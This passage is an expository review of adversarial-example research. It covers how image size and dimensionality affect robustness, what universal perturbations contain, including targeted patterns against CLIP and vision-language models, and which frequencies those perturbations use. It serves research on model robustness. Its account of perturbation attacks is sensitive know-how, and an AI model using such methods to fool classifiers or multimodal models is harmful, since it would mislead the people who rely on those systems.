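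The copied pixels contain no new information, so a network could average each block to recover the original image and be no easier to fool at the same ℓ∞ budget. Ordinary training evidently doesn't produce such a network. Adversarial training came close to doing so. As the researchers trained against stronger attacks, the effect of image size shrank and eventually disappeared, though accuracy had begun to fall by then. On about 80,000 real photographs in 12 classes, adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at the full 256×256 size than on shrunken copies. Large images are therefore not inherently a handicap, and the extra detail can help a network that has learned not to be overly sensitive to it.

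### The argument from high-dimensional geometry

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) starts from the space of possible images instead of the network. An image with d values between 0 and 1 is a point in a d-dimensional cube. When d is large, nearly every point in the cube lies close to the boundary of any region that fills half the volume, a property called concentration of measure.

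Suppose a classifier labels an image "bright" if its average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, and we give it pure noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In a large image the noise averages out, so the mean is very near 0.5. The image's ℓ2 distance from the boundary, counted as negative for dark images, has a standard deviation of about 0.29 for any number of values d. An ℓ2 change of 0.87, or three standard deviations, is enough to flip the label of 99.7% of such images, although opposite corners of the cube of possible images are 388 apart for a 224×224 RGB image.

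The theorem extends this to every possible classifier. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, and pick a random image from it. The image is either already misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label, with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this form, which corrects a misprint in the original exponent. U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, and U = 1 means the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%.

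The formula does not include the dimension, so the guarantee is no stronger for large images when the change is measured by its ℓ2 norm. It is stronger only when measured by the change per value, because the same ℓ2 norm is spread over more values. An ℓ2 norm of 1 is an RMS change of 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10 but 0.66/255 on a 224×224 image.

The argument's weak point is U, because it assumes that classes are spread out. A class that takes up only half the range of each value has a density of 2^d. For such a class on CIFAR-10, the theorem gives no guarantee for ε below about 26, an RMS change of 120/255. Photographs are far from evenly spread, partly because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than dimension, and they give an example of an image class for which size and robustness have no fundamental link.

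Conversely, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its images in a region whose volume is exponentially small in d. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localised. Localisation alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two localised classes could still lie side by side. But if the classes are localised and far enough apart, a robust classifier exists.

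### The same pictures at four sizes

Comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet can't isolate the effect of image size, because the two datasets also differ in their content and number of classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this by shrinking the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used three datasets:

- **VegSeed:** 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed
- **Food-30:** 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes
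- **ResynthDB:** 17,411 AI-generated pictures, labelled by which of ten image generators made them

They first checked whether the classes are localised. For each class, they fitted a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/d. A typical side of the box has length e^(−λ), compared with 1 for the full cube. On VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 for 32×32 images to 2.91 for 96×96 images, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ also rose from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB.

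At these values, the concentration theorem does not apply to real attacks. Even with a λ of 0.80, its guarantee starts at an RMS change of about half the full pixel range, while the attacks in the study typically needed between 0.1% and 1% of the range.

The exact values of λ are less certain. A box in d dimensions needs more than d images to have any volume, so the researchers produced at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class, and a hundred variants of each are probably less diverse than 30,000 separate photographs would be. Boxes around whole datasets were also small, with λ between 1.86 and 2.46 at 96×96. Much of the localisation therefore seems to come from what all the pictures in a dataset have in common, so it is weak evidence that the classes are far apart.

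For the main experiment, the researchers trained 192 models, one for each combination of four networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a CLIP encoder with a small classifier on top), four kinds of protection (none, adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising), four image sizes and three datasets. They attacked each correctly classified image in very small gradient steps and stopped as soon as the label changed, which gives an estimate of the smallest perturbation that works. They measured the perturbation's size as the mean squared error, ‖δ‖₂²/d, and reported the error that was enough to change the label of 90% of the images.

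As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels, this error for the most robust model at each size fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, it was lower at 400 pixels than at 64 for all 32 combinations of network and protection. The researchers conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension increases.

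### The same result in ℓ2

Mean squared error is the square of the RMS change, so it is already divided by the number of values, d. Multiplying it by d and taking the square root gives the ℓ2 norm. The next table shows this conversion at 90% success for two of the models, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30 and a standard ResNet-50 on ResynthDB.

| Pixels per side | Food-30, robust: squared error | RMS | ℓ2 | ResynthDB, standard: squared error | RMS | ℓ2 |
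|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5/255 | 2.0 | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.67/255 | 0.29 |
| 128 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1/255 | 2.7 | 1.92 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.35/255 | 0.31 |
| 256 | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4/255 | 4.1 | 8.21 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.07/255 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9/255 | 5.2 | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.06/255 | 0.16 |

On Food-30, as image size increases, the RMS error falls by a factor of 5.6 while the ℓ2 norm rises from 2.0 to 5.2. An evaluator with an ℓ2 budget of 3 would reach 90% success only on the two smaller sizes and conclude that large images are safer. With an RMS budget of 2.5/255, the same evaluator would reach 90% only on the two larger sizes and conclude the opposite. Neither evaluation is mistaken, because which size is more vulnerable depends on the unit used to measure the perturbation.

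If the attack at 400 pixels were just an enlarged copy of the one at 64, its RMS would stay the same and its ℓ2 norm would be 12.3. If the network behaved as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predict for untrained networks, and the images started equally far from a different label, the ℓ2 norm would stay at 2.0. The actual norm is 5.2, so the attacker gains something from the finer pixels, but less than the theory for untrained networks would suggest.

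The ResynthDB model became easier to fool in every unit as images got larger, although not steadily in ℓ2. A 400-pixel image has 39 times as many values as a 64-pixel one, so the ℓ2 norm falls only if the mean squared error falls more than 39-fold. This happened for none of the 16 combinations of network and protection on Food-30, and for seven on ResynthDB, all of them MobileNets or ResNets. Also on ResynthDB, the norm was almost unchanged for one other MobileNet and rose for all the EfficientNets and CLIP models. The type of network seems to matter as much as the image size.

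Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest on ResynthDB because the task relies on weaker cues. This is plausible because an image generator may leave faint traces in the fine detail, which disappear when the picture shrinks to 64 pixels. A network that relies on these traces at 400 pixels would be more accurate but also easier to fool. However, such small perturbations may not survive in an ordinary image file, which stores values in steps of 1/255. Rounding would erase nearly all of a change with an RMS of 0.06/255.

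### The extra cost of choosing the label

The same study also measured how much more perturbation a targeted attack needs, and its theoretical part extends the concentration argument to this case. If every class takes up at least a share V of the cube, and an attacker can reach some other label within an ℓ2 distance ε, then the attacker can reach a chosen label by going about √(ln(1/V)/π) further. For 1,000 classes of equal volume, this extra distance is about 1.5. It doesn't depend on d, so the extra change per value becomes negligible as images grow. But this theorem also assumes spread-out classes, and the study found no such classes in its own data.

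The experiments used the most robust model at each size. On VegSeed, the squared error that targeted attacks needed for 90% success, averaged over target classes, was 3.8 times the untargeted figure at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On Food-30, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB, it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels and then rose to 3.9. The norm scales with the square root of the squared error, so a targeted perturbation needs roughly one and a half to two times the norm of an untargeted one. For the hardest target class, it needs up to about two and a half times.

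Choosing which wrong label the model gives takes only modestly more perturbation. Whether this extra amount shrinks as images get larger again depends on the unit. In squared error, it shrank on all three datasets. In ℓ2, it shrank from 2.7 to 2.3 on VegSeed but grew from 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30 and from 0.8 to 1.2 on ResynthDB.

### Resizing experiments that disagree

Several older experiments kept the ℓ∞ budget fixed and changed the image size. Their results don't neatly match the expectation that larger images favour the attacker.

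In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN images and trained similar standard networks at each size. As the images grew, robustness rose and then fell under every attack except Carlini-Wagner, the only one that used ℓ2. Under that attack, robustness didn't drop for very small images. The researchers counted only images that the network originally classified correctly, so lower clean accuracy can't directly explain the poor results at small sizes. They suspect that networks overfit when the images are too small.

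Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested four small-image datasets at half, normal and double size, with ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Networks were most robust at the smallest size on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. On CIFAR-100, they were most robust at the original 32×32 size. Pan and Zufelt attribute this to the network's difficulty learning the 100 classes at 16×16 and the extra pixels available to the attacker at 64×64. On ImageNet at 56, 112 and 224 pixels, the attacks cut accuracy to 3.1% or less at every size, which was too low for a useful comparison.

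Defences that compress or smooth the image often reversed the order at small budgets, making larger images more robust. This is probably because compression destroys much of the useful content of a 14×14 image but leaves enough in a larger one. At 16/255, the advantage often disappeared. All these studies used a different network for each image size, and how well a network has learned its task can matter more than the number of pixels.

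*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) avoids this problem by attacking one trained network at two image sizes. The network is a vision transformer that takes 384×384 inputs and has to tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. Both are 32×32, so the system enlarges them first, and the attacker can change either the original or the enlarged image. The score is the chance that the detector correctly ranks a random pair of images, one from each dataset, so 50% is guessing. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, the score fell from 98.0% to 93.1% when the attacker changed the original and to 41.3% when the attacker changed the enlarged image.

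The pictures and the network were identical, so the difference comes from the higher resolution, which gives the attacker 144 times as many values to set. Fort found the smaller images harder to attack in ℓ2 as well. This is the clearest evidence that resolution itself helps an attacker, although it comes from attacks on only 32 images and the task isn't ordinary classification.

### Directions in which images never vary

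One explanation for these results is that most of the extra values in a large image are redundant. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) distinguish the ambient dimension (our d) from the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways images vary around a typical example. For CIFAR-10, the ambient dimension is 3,072, while estimates of the intrinsic dimension from three methods are 9, 28 and 32.

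Real images vary along only a few of the directions in input space. In all the other directions, a network's weights contribute only a constant on ordinary images, so training does not push those weights to zero. An attacker can therefore change the output by moving an image in those directions. Haldar and colleagues prove this for two-layer networks trained to convergence on clustered data. As the gap widens between the number of input dimensions and the number of directions in which the data vary, the ℓ∞ change that suffices for an attack shrinks towards zero, while the ℓ2 change levels off at a constant. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a similar ℓ2 result for untrained networks using a different method.

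They tested this by adding a plain grey border to MNIST digits, which increases d without adding any information. A border is a useful control because, unlike enlargement, it leaves the digit and any perturbation of the digit with the same norm in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Networks trained on the wider images were easier to fool. The ℓ2 change needed to fool them fell at first and then levelled off, as predicted. They also trained networks to separate dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. One estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8, while the ambient dimension grew 25-fold and the networks became more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks.

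This account explains why image size matters less after adversarial training. The attacks used in training move images in every direction, so training includes examples of changes the network should ignore. The account fits the ResynthDB results less well if the fine detail in those images contains information about the label, because some of the added dimensions are then useful. The proof is also for much simpler networks than those in the experiments.

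### From single images to universal patterns

All the attacks in these experiments were image-specific. Extending the results to universal perturbations is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have made such perturbations for the same pictures at several sizes.

There are reasons to expect a similar effect. A single linear neuron has the same gradient for every image, so a universal attack gets the full √d gain. In the proof by Haldar and colleagues, the perturbation that leaves the space of real images points in one fixed direction and only its sign depends on the class, so with two classes it is a targeted universal perturbation.

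In a deep network, however, a universal attack can use only the part of the gradient that many images share. To first order, it can raise the average loss by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of the average gradient. That norm never exceeds the average of the individual gradients' ℓ1 norms and may be far smaller. If the network's extra sensitivity on large images lies in fine detail that differs between photographs, higher resolution will help image-specific attacks but may hardly help universal ones.

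In the closest comparison, by Mummadi and colleagues, universal attacks on standard models needed a smaller ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet classes than on CIFAR-10 (8.4/255 against 14.9/255). We would expect this from the difference in image size, but the networks and classes differed too. If both perturbations change every pixel value by the full limit, the ImageNet perturbation is the larger one in ℓ2 for any image more than 57 pixels wide.

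## What universal patterns contain, and how this differs between datasets

When Park and colleagues magnified their ℓ2 universal patterns for the ten classes of ImageNet-M10, they saw dog and cat heads, birds, an insect, mushrooms and the outlines of cars and trucks. Image-specific perturbations aimed at the same classes looked like noise, even when magnified. The norm, budget and image size limit the patterns an attack can return, but they don't explain why a pattern aimed at "bird" should contain a bird's head. People are good at finding shapes in texture, and the shapes they notice may have nothing to do with why the attack works, so Park and colleagues ran two tests.

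### Which parts of a pattern work alone

In the first test, the patch test from the section on norms, they tried 64 random 80×80 patches of each pattern one at a time, each covering about 13% of the image. A faint patch of an ℓ2 pattern might fail only because it is faint, so they scaled all the patches up to the norm of the strongest one. Under both norms, the patches that most often produced the target label were also the easiest to recognise as part of the target.

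This connects what people see in the pattern with what the network responds to, and the scaling rules out the simplest alternative explanation. But Park and colleagues judged for themselves how recognisable the patches were, using pictures sorted by success rate. The evidence would be more convincing if people who didn't know the success rates had guessed each patch's class. The contrast with image-specific perturbations is also based only on appearance, since Park and colleagues report no patch success rates for them.

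### Shifting the pattern

In the second test, they shifted patterns aimed at "bird" across the image in four-pixel steps, wrapping them around at the edges. They made an image-specific perturbation for each of 256 test images and tried its shifted copies only on that image. They also tried ten universal patterns of the same norm on all 256 images and averaged the results.

The success rate of the image-specific perturbations fell to 10%, which is chance with ten classes, once they were shifted by more than eight pixels (less than 4% of the image's width). The universal patterns kept some of their effect at much larger shifts. Results were similar when the pattern did not wrap around the edges, and universal ℓ2 patterns on CIFAR-10 were also robust to shifts.

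Park and colleagues sketch an argument for why this should happen. Let T be a shift and δ a universal pattern for some target:

1. A shifted photograph T(x) is about as likely to occur as x itself, so δ should work on it too. The classifier gives T(x) + δ the target label.
2. Suppose that shifting a whole picture doesn't change its label. Shifting T(x) + δ back gives x + T⁻¹(δ), which must also get the target label.
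3. The shifted pattern T⁻¹(δ) therefore works on x. Since x could be almost any photograph, T⁻¹(δ) is universal as well.

The first step fails for an image-specific perturbation, which only has to work on one image, x. If both assumptions held exactly, a universal pattern would work equally well at every position. Real patterns lose some of their effect when moved, so at least one assumption is only roughly true. Photographers tend to put the subject near the centre, and convolutional networks are not completely insensitive to position. The same reasoning applies to any change that turns typical photographs into other typical photographs, such as mirroring.

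The argument does not require a universal pattern to look like anything. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, found that these networks are sensitive to single Fourier waves, which are plain stripes with a fixed spacing and direction. They used these waves to build universal perturbations that work at any position. Stripes therefore have the shift tolerance that Park and colleagues count as a second way in which universal patterns resemble human vision. Shift tolerance follows largely from universality, so only the patch test is evidence about recognisable content.

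Universal patterns tolerate alteration only up to a point. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) applied random combinations of rotation, scaling, shearing, shifting and brightness changes to patterns, then counted how many still reached 60% effectiveness on the test images. Patterns optimised to survive such changes scored at least 53.4% higher on this measure than ordinary ones.

Shift tolerance may explain why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' five patterns for GoogLeNet looked alike but were nearly perpendicular. They took the small inner products between the patterns as a sign of diversity, but Park and colleagues doubt that the inner product is the right measure of it. A bird's head moved by 30 pixels barely overlaps with its old position, so the inner product is close to zero although the content is the same. Park and colleagues' own search produced similar-looking patterns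 from different starting points. Adding a penalty that pushed the network's internal responses to the patterns apart mostly rearranged the same shapes.

The shapes become obvious only when the base set has about 64 images or more, but a base set of altered copies of a single photograph gives similar, fainter shapes. A pattern may therefore be recognisable partly because it has to work under many small variations, and not only because it has to work on many different objects.

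### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and finer labels

Park and colleagues made ℓ2 patterns for four combinations of images and labels.

| Images and labels | Image size | Classes | ℓ2 budget | Appearance of the patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 10 | 1.0 | shapes that fill most of the image; sometimes nothing recognisable for bird and cat |
| ImageNet-M10 | 224×224 | 10 | 6.0 | a few local shapes |
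| ImageNet-M10, finer labels | 224×224 | 60 | 6.0 | a different pattern for each type of bird |
| Full ImageNet | 224×224 | 1,000 | 6.0 | many recognisable, but hand-picked |

The patch test was not run on CIFAR-10 because the recognisable part already took up most of the pattern. The bird and cat patterns had no recognisable content, but they came from failed searches, so they provide little evidence of what a CIFAR-10 network has learned about either class. For full ImageNet, Park and colleagues chose the classes with the clearest patterns, so their examples show that recognisable patterns exist with 1,000 classes, but not how common they are.

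Dataset, image size, number of classes and budget vary together across these experiments, so no single cause can be isolated. But CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-M10 both have ten classes and similar budgets per value, so image size or the photographs themselves probably explain why the CIFAR-10 patterns fill the image while the ImageNet-M10 patterns contain local shapes. The subject of a CIFAR-10 picture usually fills the frame, and an 80×80 patch of an ImageNet-M10 image corresponds to only about 11×11 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. Shrinking the ImageNet-M10 photographs to 32×32 and repeating the attack at the same RMS budget would show which of the two matters more.

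The comparison between coarse and fine labels is much better controlled, because the photographs and their size stay the same. Park and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the 60 original ImageNet classes within ImageNet-M10, including six types of bird, and made a pattern for each type. They could make out a chicken's outline in one pattern and an ostrich's neck in another, and several patterns had the distinctive colours of their species. On the ten-class network, by contrast, repeated searches for the target "feline" had produced similar-looking patterns. The labels that a network learns to distinguish therefore affect what its universal patterns contain.

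The ten-class network may still distinguish ostriches from other birds. An attacker targeting "bird" needs only one pattern that raises the bird score, and may find the same one every time even if the network also responds to a long neck. Park and colleagues leave open whether a search could recover the separate types of bird from the ten-class network.

### Patterns that resemble a whole street scene

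Segmentation networks label every pixel, so an attacker can choose a complete scene for them to output. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen and colleagues (2017) did this with Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with 19 classes such as road, building and person. Using images of 1024×512 pixels, they took the labels of one street scene as the target and searched for a pattern that makes the network output this scene for every other photograph.

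| ℓ∞ budget | Pixels with the target label, new photographs |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.9% |
| 5/255 | 80.3% |
| 10/255 | 91.0% |
| 20/255 | 96.3% |

The percentages would be well above zero without any attack, because most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. Even so, 91% is striking, because a person looking at the image still clearly sees mainly the original street.

At 20/255, people can recognise the target scene in the pattern. Buildings and fences appear mostly as horizontal and vertical edges. When the researchers fed the pattern to the network by itself, the output closely resembled the target. They suggest that the attack exploits networks' normally useful ability to recognise objects at low contrast, which lets faint edges override the strong edges of the real street.

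The pattern's resemblance to the target scene is less surprising than a bird's head in a classifier's pattern, because the attacker specifies what should appear at each position. The pattern must therefore contain evidence for "building" wherever the target scene has a building. This evidence takes the form of building-like edges, which is the informative part of the result.

The pattern looks like a street to people and made the first segmentation network output that street, but it disrupted the output of a second one, PSPNet, without reproducing the scene. When Metzen and colleagues added the pattern to photographs, the overlap between PSPNet's output and the correct labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, while the overlap with the target scene was only 9.5%.

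### CLIP patterns that look like buildings

The closest recent work to a replication is Huang and colleagues' attack on CLIP. Untargeted patterns usually look like abstract texture, but many from this attack resembled buildings, mixed with shapes like nonsense writing. As the pool of encoders grew from 16 to 64, the buildings became clearer and the attack succeeded more often.

The attack uses two sets of images, the encoders' training data and the base set. To separate their effects, Huang and colleagues used four encoders that others had trained further on aerial and satellite images. The resulting patterns looked like aerial images, whether the base set was ImageNet or the aerial images themselves. With their ordinary encoders, replacing ImageNet with another collection of everyday photographs hardly changed the average success rate (69.2% and 65.4%). A pattern's appearance therefore seems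 to depend much more on the encoder's training images than on the base set. The evidence is visual and comes from one specialised collection.

The encoders did not usually label the perturbed pictures as buildings, however. One CLIP encoder assigned these labels most often:

| Dataset | Most frequent label with the pattern added | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Food101, photographs of dishes | cheese plate | 17% |
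| SUN397, photographs of places | cheese factory | 31% |
| ImageNet | jay | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | ray | 99% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | ice warning | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | ship | 88% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that people and models find different meanings in the same pattern. The table only partly supports this, because CLIP had to choose from each dataset's labels and could not answer with a building when the labels were all dishes. SUN397 is a fairer test because its labels include many kinds of buildings, and CLIP's most common answer there was a cheese factory.

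When vision-language models could answer freely, some of their answers matched what people see. LLaVA-7B described a perturbed photograph of a waterfall as a book cover with a building on it, and MiniGPT-4 reported a city scene containing words. Book and album covers came up repeatedly, which fits the writing-like shapes in the patterns. The few published examples are not enough to show how often the models' answers match what people see.

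Targeted patterns are more straightforward than untargeted ones. Huang and colleagues optimised a pattern towards a sentence about a great white shark flying over a bridge. When they added it to an image of a city at dusk, all four vision-language models mentioned a shark in their descriptions. No one appears to have repeated the patch and shift tests on vision-language models.

### Which input dominates the class scores

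Looking at patterns has limits, so another approach compares the network's outputs. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the 2025 universal attack) gave a network three inputs: an image, a perturbation alone, and their sum. For each input they recorded all the class scores, 1,000 numbers for an ImageNet network. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores for the sum and the scores for each part. This correlation is 1 when two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

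Suppose a classifier with only three classes gives scores of (6, 2, 1) to the image, (1, 2, 6) to the pattern and (2, 2, 7) to their sum. The sum's scores have a correlation of −0.65 with the image's scores and 0.98 with the pattern's, so the pattern dominates.

To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 random pairs. In 445 cases, the VGG-19 network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these it was the photograph with the higher correlation. In the other 555 cases, the network gave the sum a third label, and neither photograph dominated as clearly.

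They then used one photograph and several perturbations:

- **Random noise:** With a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, the image's correlation with the sum was still 0.91.
- **Targeted universal pattern ("sea lion"):** The pattern correlated strongly with the sum, and the image's correlation was close to zero.
- **Untargeted universal pattern:** The pattern still dominated, but less.
- **Image-specific perturbations:** The image correlated more strongly with the sum than the perturbation did, even though the label was wrong.

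Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal pattern contains features of its own and that images behave "like noise" to it. An image-specific perturbation contributes little by itself and forms features only when combined with its image. This fits the shift test, where moving such a perturbation away from the details it matched destroyed its effect.

If images act only as noise to a targeted universal pattern, an attacker should be able to use almost any photographs as the base set. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two collections of everyday scenes and one of places, averaging results over eight target classes. On VGG-16, the targeted success rate was 75.0% with ImageNet photographs and between 73.4% and 75.1% with the other three collections. On ResNet-152, it was 66.3% with ImageNet and between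 62.5% and 65.7% with the others. The largest drop was on VGG-19, from 71.6% with ImageNet to 64.5% with photographs of places.

A targeted universal pattern must dominate the image to some extent for the attack to succeed. If nearly every image ends up as "sea lion", the top score can't depend much on the image. The correlation shows that the other 999 scores also follow the pattern, which the attack did not require. It doesn't show what the pattern contains, because stripes that strongly excite the network could dominate in the same way as a recognisable sea lion.

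Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, later used 100 images to trace the pattern's dominance over the image through the layers of VGG-19. The image had more influence in the first few layers. In later layers, the similarity between the network's response to the pattern alone and its response to the image plus the pattern was about 0.75. For image-specific perturbations, this similarity stayed near zero in every layer. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that universal patterns also make the activity in deep layers less evenly spread, which they interpret as the network becoming more certain.

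How strongly a universal pattern dominates an image depends on the image as well as the pattern. A universal pattern aimed at "red panda" had a targeted success rate of around 40% on the most resistant ImageNet classes and 100% on the least resistant. Resistant classes tend to have fine, repeated detail, like a peacock's feathers, and vulnerable ones tend to be plain, like a white washbasin. The single photograph in the 2020 experiment therefore can't represent all of ImageNet.

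### Low, middle and high frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and produce smooth shading, while high-frequency waves change within a few pixels and produce fine texture and sharp edges. Most of a photograph's energy is at low and middle frequencies, so the image would interfere less with a pattern made of fine detail.

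Zhang and colleagues conclude in the 2021 paper that a universal perturbation that fools a network on most images is a strictly high-frequency phenomenon. They ran the universal attack with a filter inside the search loop, so that it could use only some of the waves. With a high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies, the fooling rates at an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255 fell only moderately:

| Network | No filter | High-pass filter |
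|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.4% | 91.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 86.0% | 84.4% |
| VGG-16 | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| VGG-19 | 94.4% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.7% | 78.4% |

Forcing the pattern to be smooth, either with a low-pass filter or a penalty on sharp changes, substantially reduced the fooling rate.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests a reason. They combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. To people, the result mostly looks like the first photograph, but in one version of the test, VGG-19 gave it the second photograph's label in 20.4% of cases and the first one's in only 0.5%. A universal pattern made of fine detail may similarly affect the network's output more than the photograph it is added to.

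Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, seem to disagree. They divided the frequencies into three bands and found that patterns limited to the middle band had much higher fooling rates than those limited to the low or high band. On ResNet-50, patterns limited to the middle band had a fooling rate of 84.9%, slightly higher than the 84.2% of the ordinary 2016 algorithm. Adding the high band raised the fooling rate to 91.7%.

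Most of the disagreement is about which frequencies count as "high". On VGG-19, Zhang and colleagues' filter removed only the waves with fewer than 30 cycles across the image in both directions. For a 224×224 image, that is about 7% of all the waves, and the finest of them repeat every seven or eight pixels. Deng and Karam cut the image into 8×8 blocks and classed 44 of the 64 frequencies in each block as middle. By a rough conversion, 43 of those 44 would pass through Zhang and colleagues' filter. The two results are consistent if universal patterns on these networks depend mainly on detail a few pixels wide, which Zhang and colleagues call high frequency and Deng and Karam call middle.

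Deng and Karam's budget also needs some care. Instead of one norm limit for the image, they set a separate limit for each frequency, based on how easily people notice a change. Adding up the squared limits gives the largest change each band allowed:

| Band | Frequencies per block | Largest possible RMS change |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 6.7/255 |
| Middle | 44 | 13.7/255 |
| High | 10 | 17.9/255 |

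The middle band's advantage over the high band is fairly convincing, because the middle band had a smaller total allowance. Its advantage over the low band is harder to interpret, because the low band had only half the allowance. The middle band could also exceed the ordinary attack's maximum of 10/255, so its slightly higher fooling rate doesn't show that it is more effective at the same norm.

### Can a high-frequency pattern be recognisable?

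High-frequency patterns can contain bird heads and truck outlines, not just static, because sharp edges are also high-frequency. For example, a row of eight pixels with values 0, 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9 has a dark area next to a bright one. A crude high-pass filter subtracts from each value the average of that value and its two neighbours. Ignoring the ends of the row, this leaves 0, 0, 0, −3, 3, 0, 0, 0, so the flat areas disappear and the edge stays where it was.

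A photograph of a bird filtered in this way becomes something like a line drawing. Each line is only a few pixels wide, so it contains high frequencies, but the lines are arranged over a hundred pixels or more, and people recognise the arrangement. A sharp edge also contains low frequencies, which the filter removes without erasing the outline. Zhang and colleagues count sharp edges as high-frequency content. The false edges that Khrulkov and Oseledets saw in their patterns, and the building edges in the street-scene attack, fit both descriptions.

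These findings don't contradict each other in principle, but it remains unclear whether the recognisable part of a pattern is necessary for the attack to work. Zhang and colleagues filtered untargeted patterns on older 1,000-class networks, while Park and colleagues examined targeted patterns on ResNet-18. A direct test would be to filter the "bird" patterns more and more strongly, and at each step ask people to name the target and measure the attack's success rate. If the attack kept working after people could no longer see a bird, the visible bird would be a by-product.

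People and networks also differ in the frequencies they use. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) added noise at different frequencies and measured when recognition failed. People relied on a band only one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Networks used a wider band, so a single pattern can contain both detail that people use and detail that affects only the network. Adversarial training widened the band further, making it less like the human one. This doesn't quite fit the view that robust models see more as people do, although their universal patterns are easier to recognise.

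### Frequencies on other datasets and newer models

The filtering results for universal patterns come from convolutional networks on ImageNet, and work on image-specific attacks suggests that they may not hold for other datasets. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset rather than being consistently high or low, with sharp differences between CIFAR-10 models and models trained on subsets of ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while models for Tiny ImageNet, a set of reduced ImageNet pictures, were much more vulnerable to low ones. It attributes the frequency pattern to the model as well as the dataset.

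The type of network matters too. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found transformers more resistant than convolutional networks to high-frequency perturbations. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) similarly found that attacks on convolutional networks were most effective at middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers at low and middle frequencies. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), perturbations for a standard ImageNet transformer had less high-frequency content than those for a standard CIFAR-10 model, but a lot of middle-frequency content. This comparison changes both the dataset and the budget (8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet).

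For vision-language models, the choice of frequency band made little difference. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted image-specific attacks at 8/255 to one band at a time and tested them on 400 samples. Low-frequency attacks succeeded in 79.0% of cases and high-frequency attacks in 82.3%.

An image-specific attack can use whichever frequencies work on its image, while a universal one has to compete with the content of every photograph, so the two may well use different frequencies on the same model. If transformers do respond more to coarse structure, their universal patterns should contain more of it than those in the 2021 experiments. The large building-like shapes in the CLIP patterns would fit this, but Huang and colleagues did not analyse the frequencies of their patterns, and their encoders also included convolutional networks.

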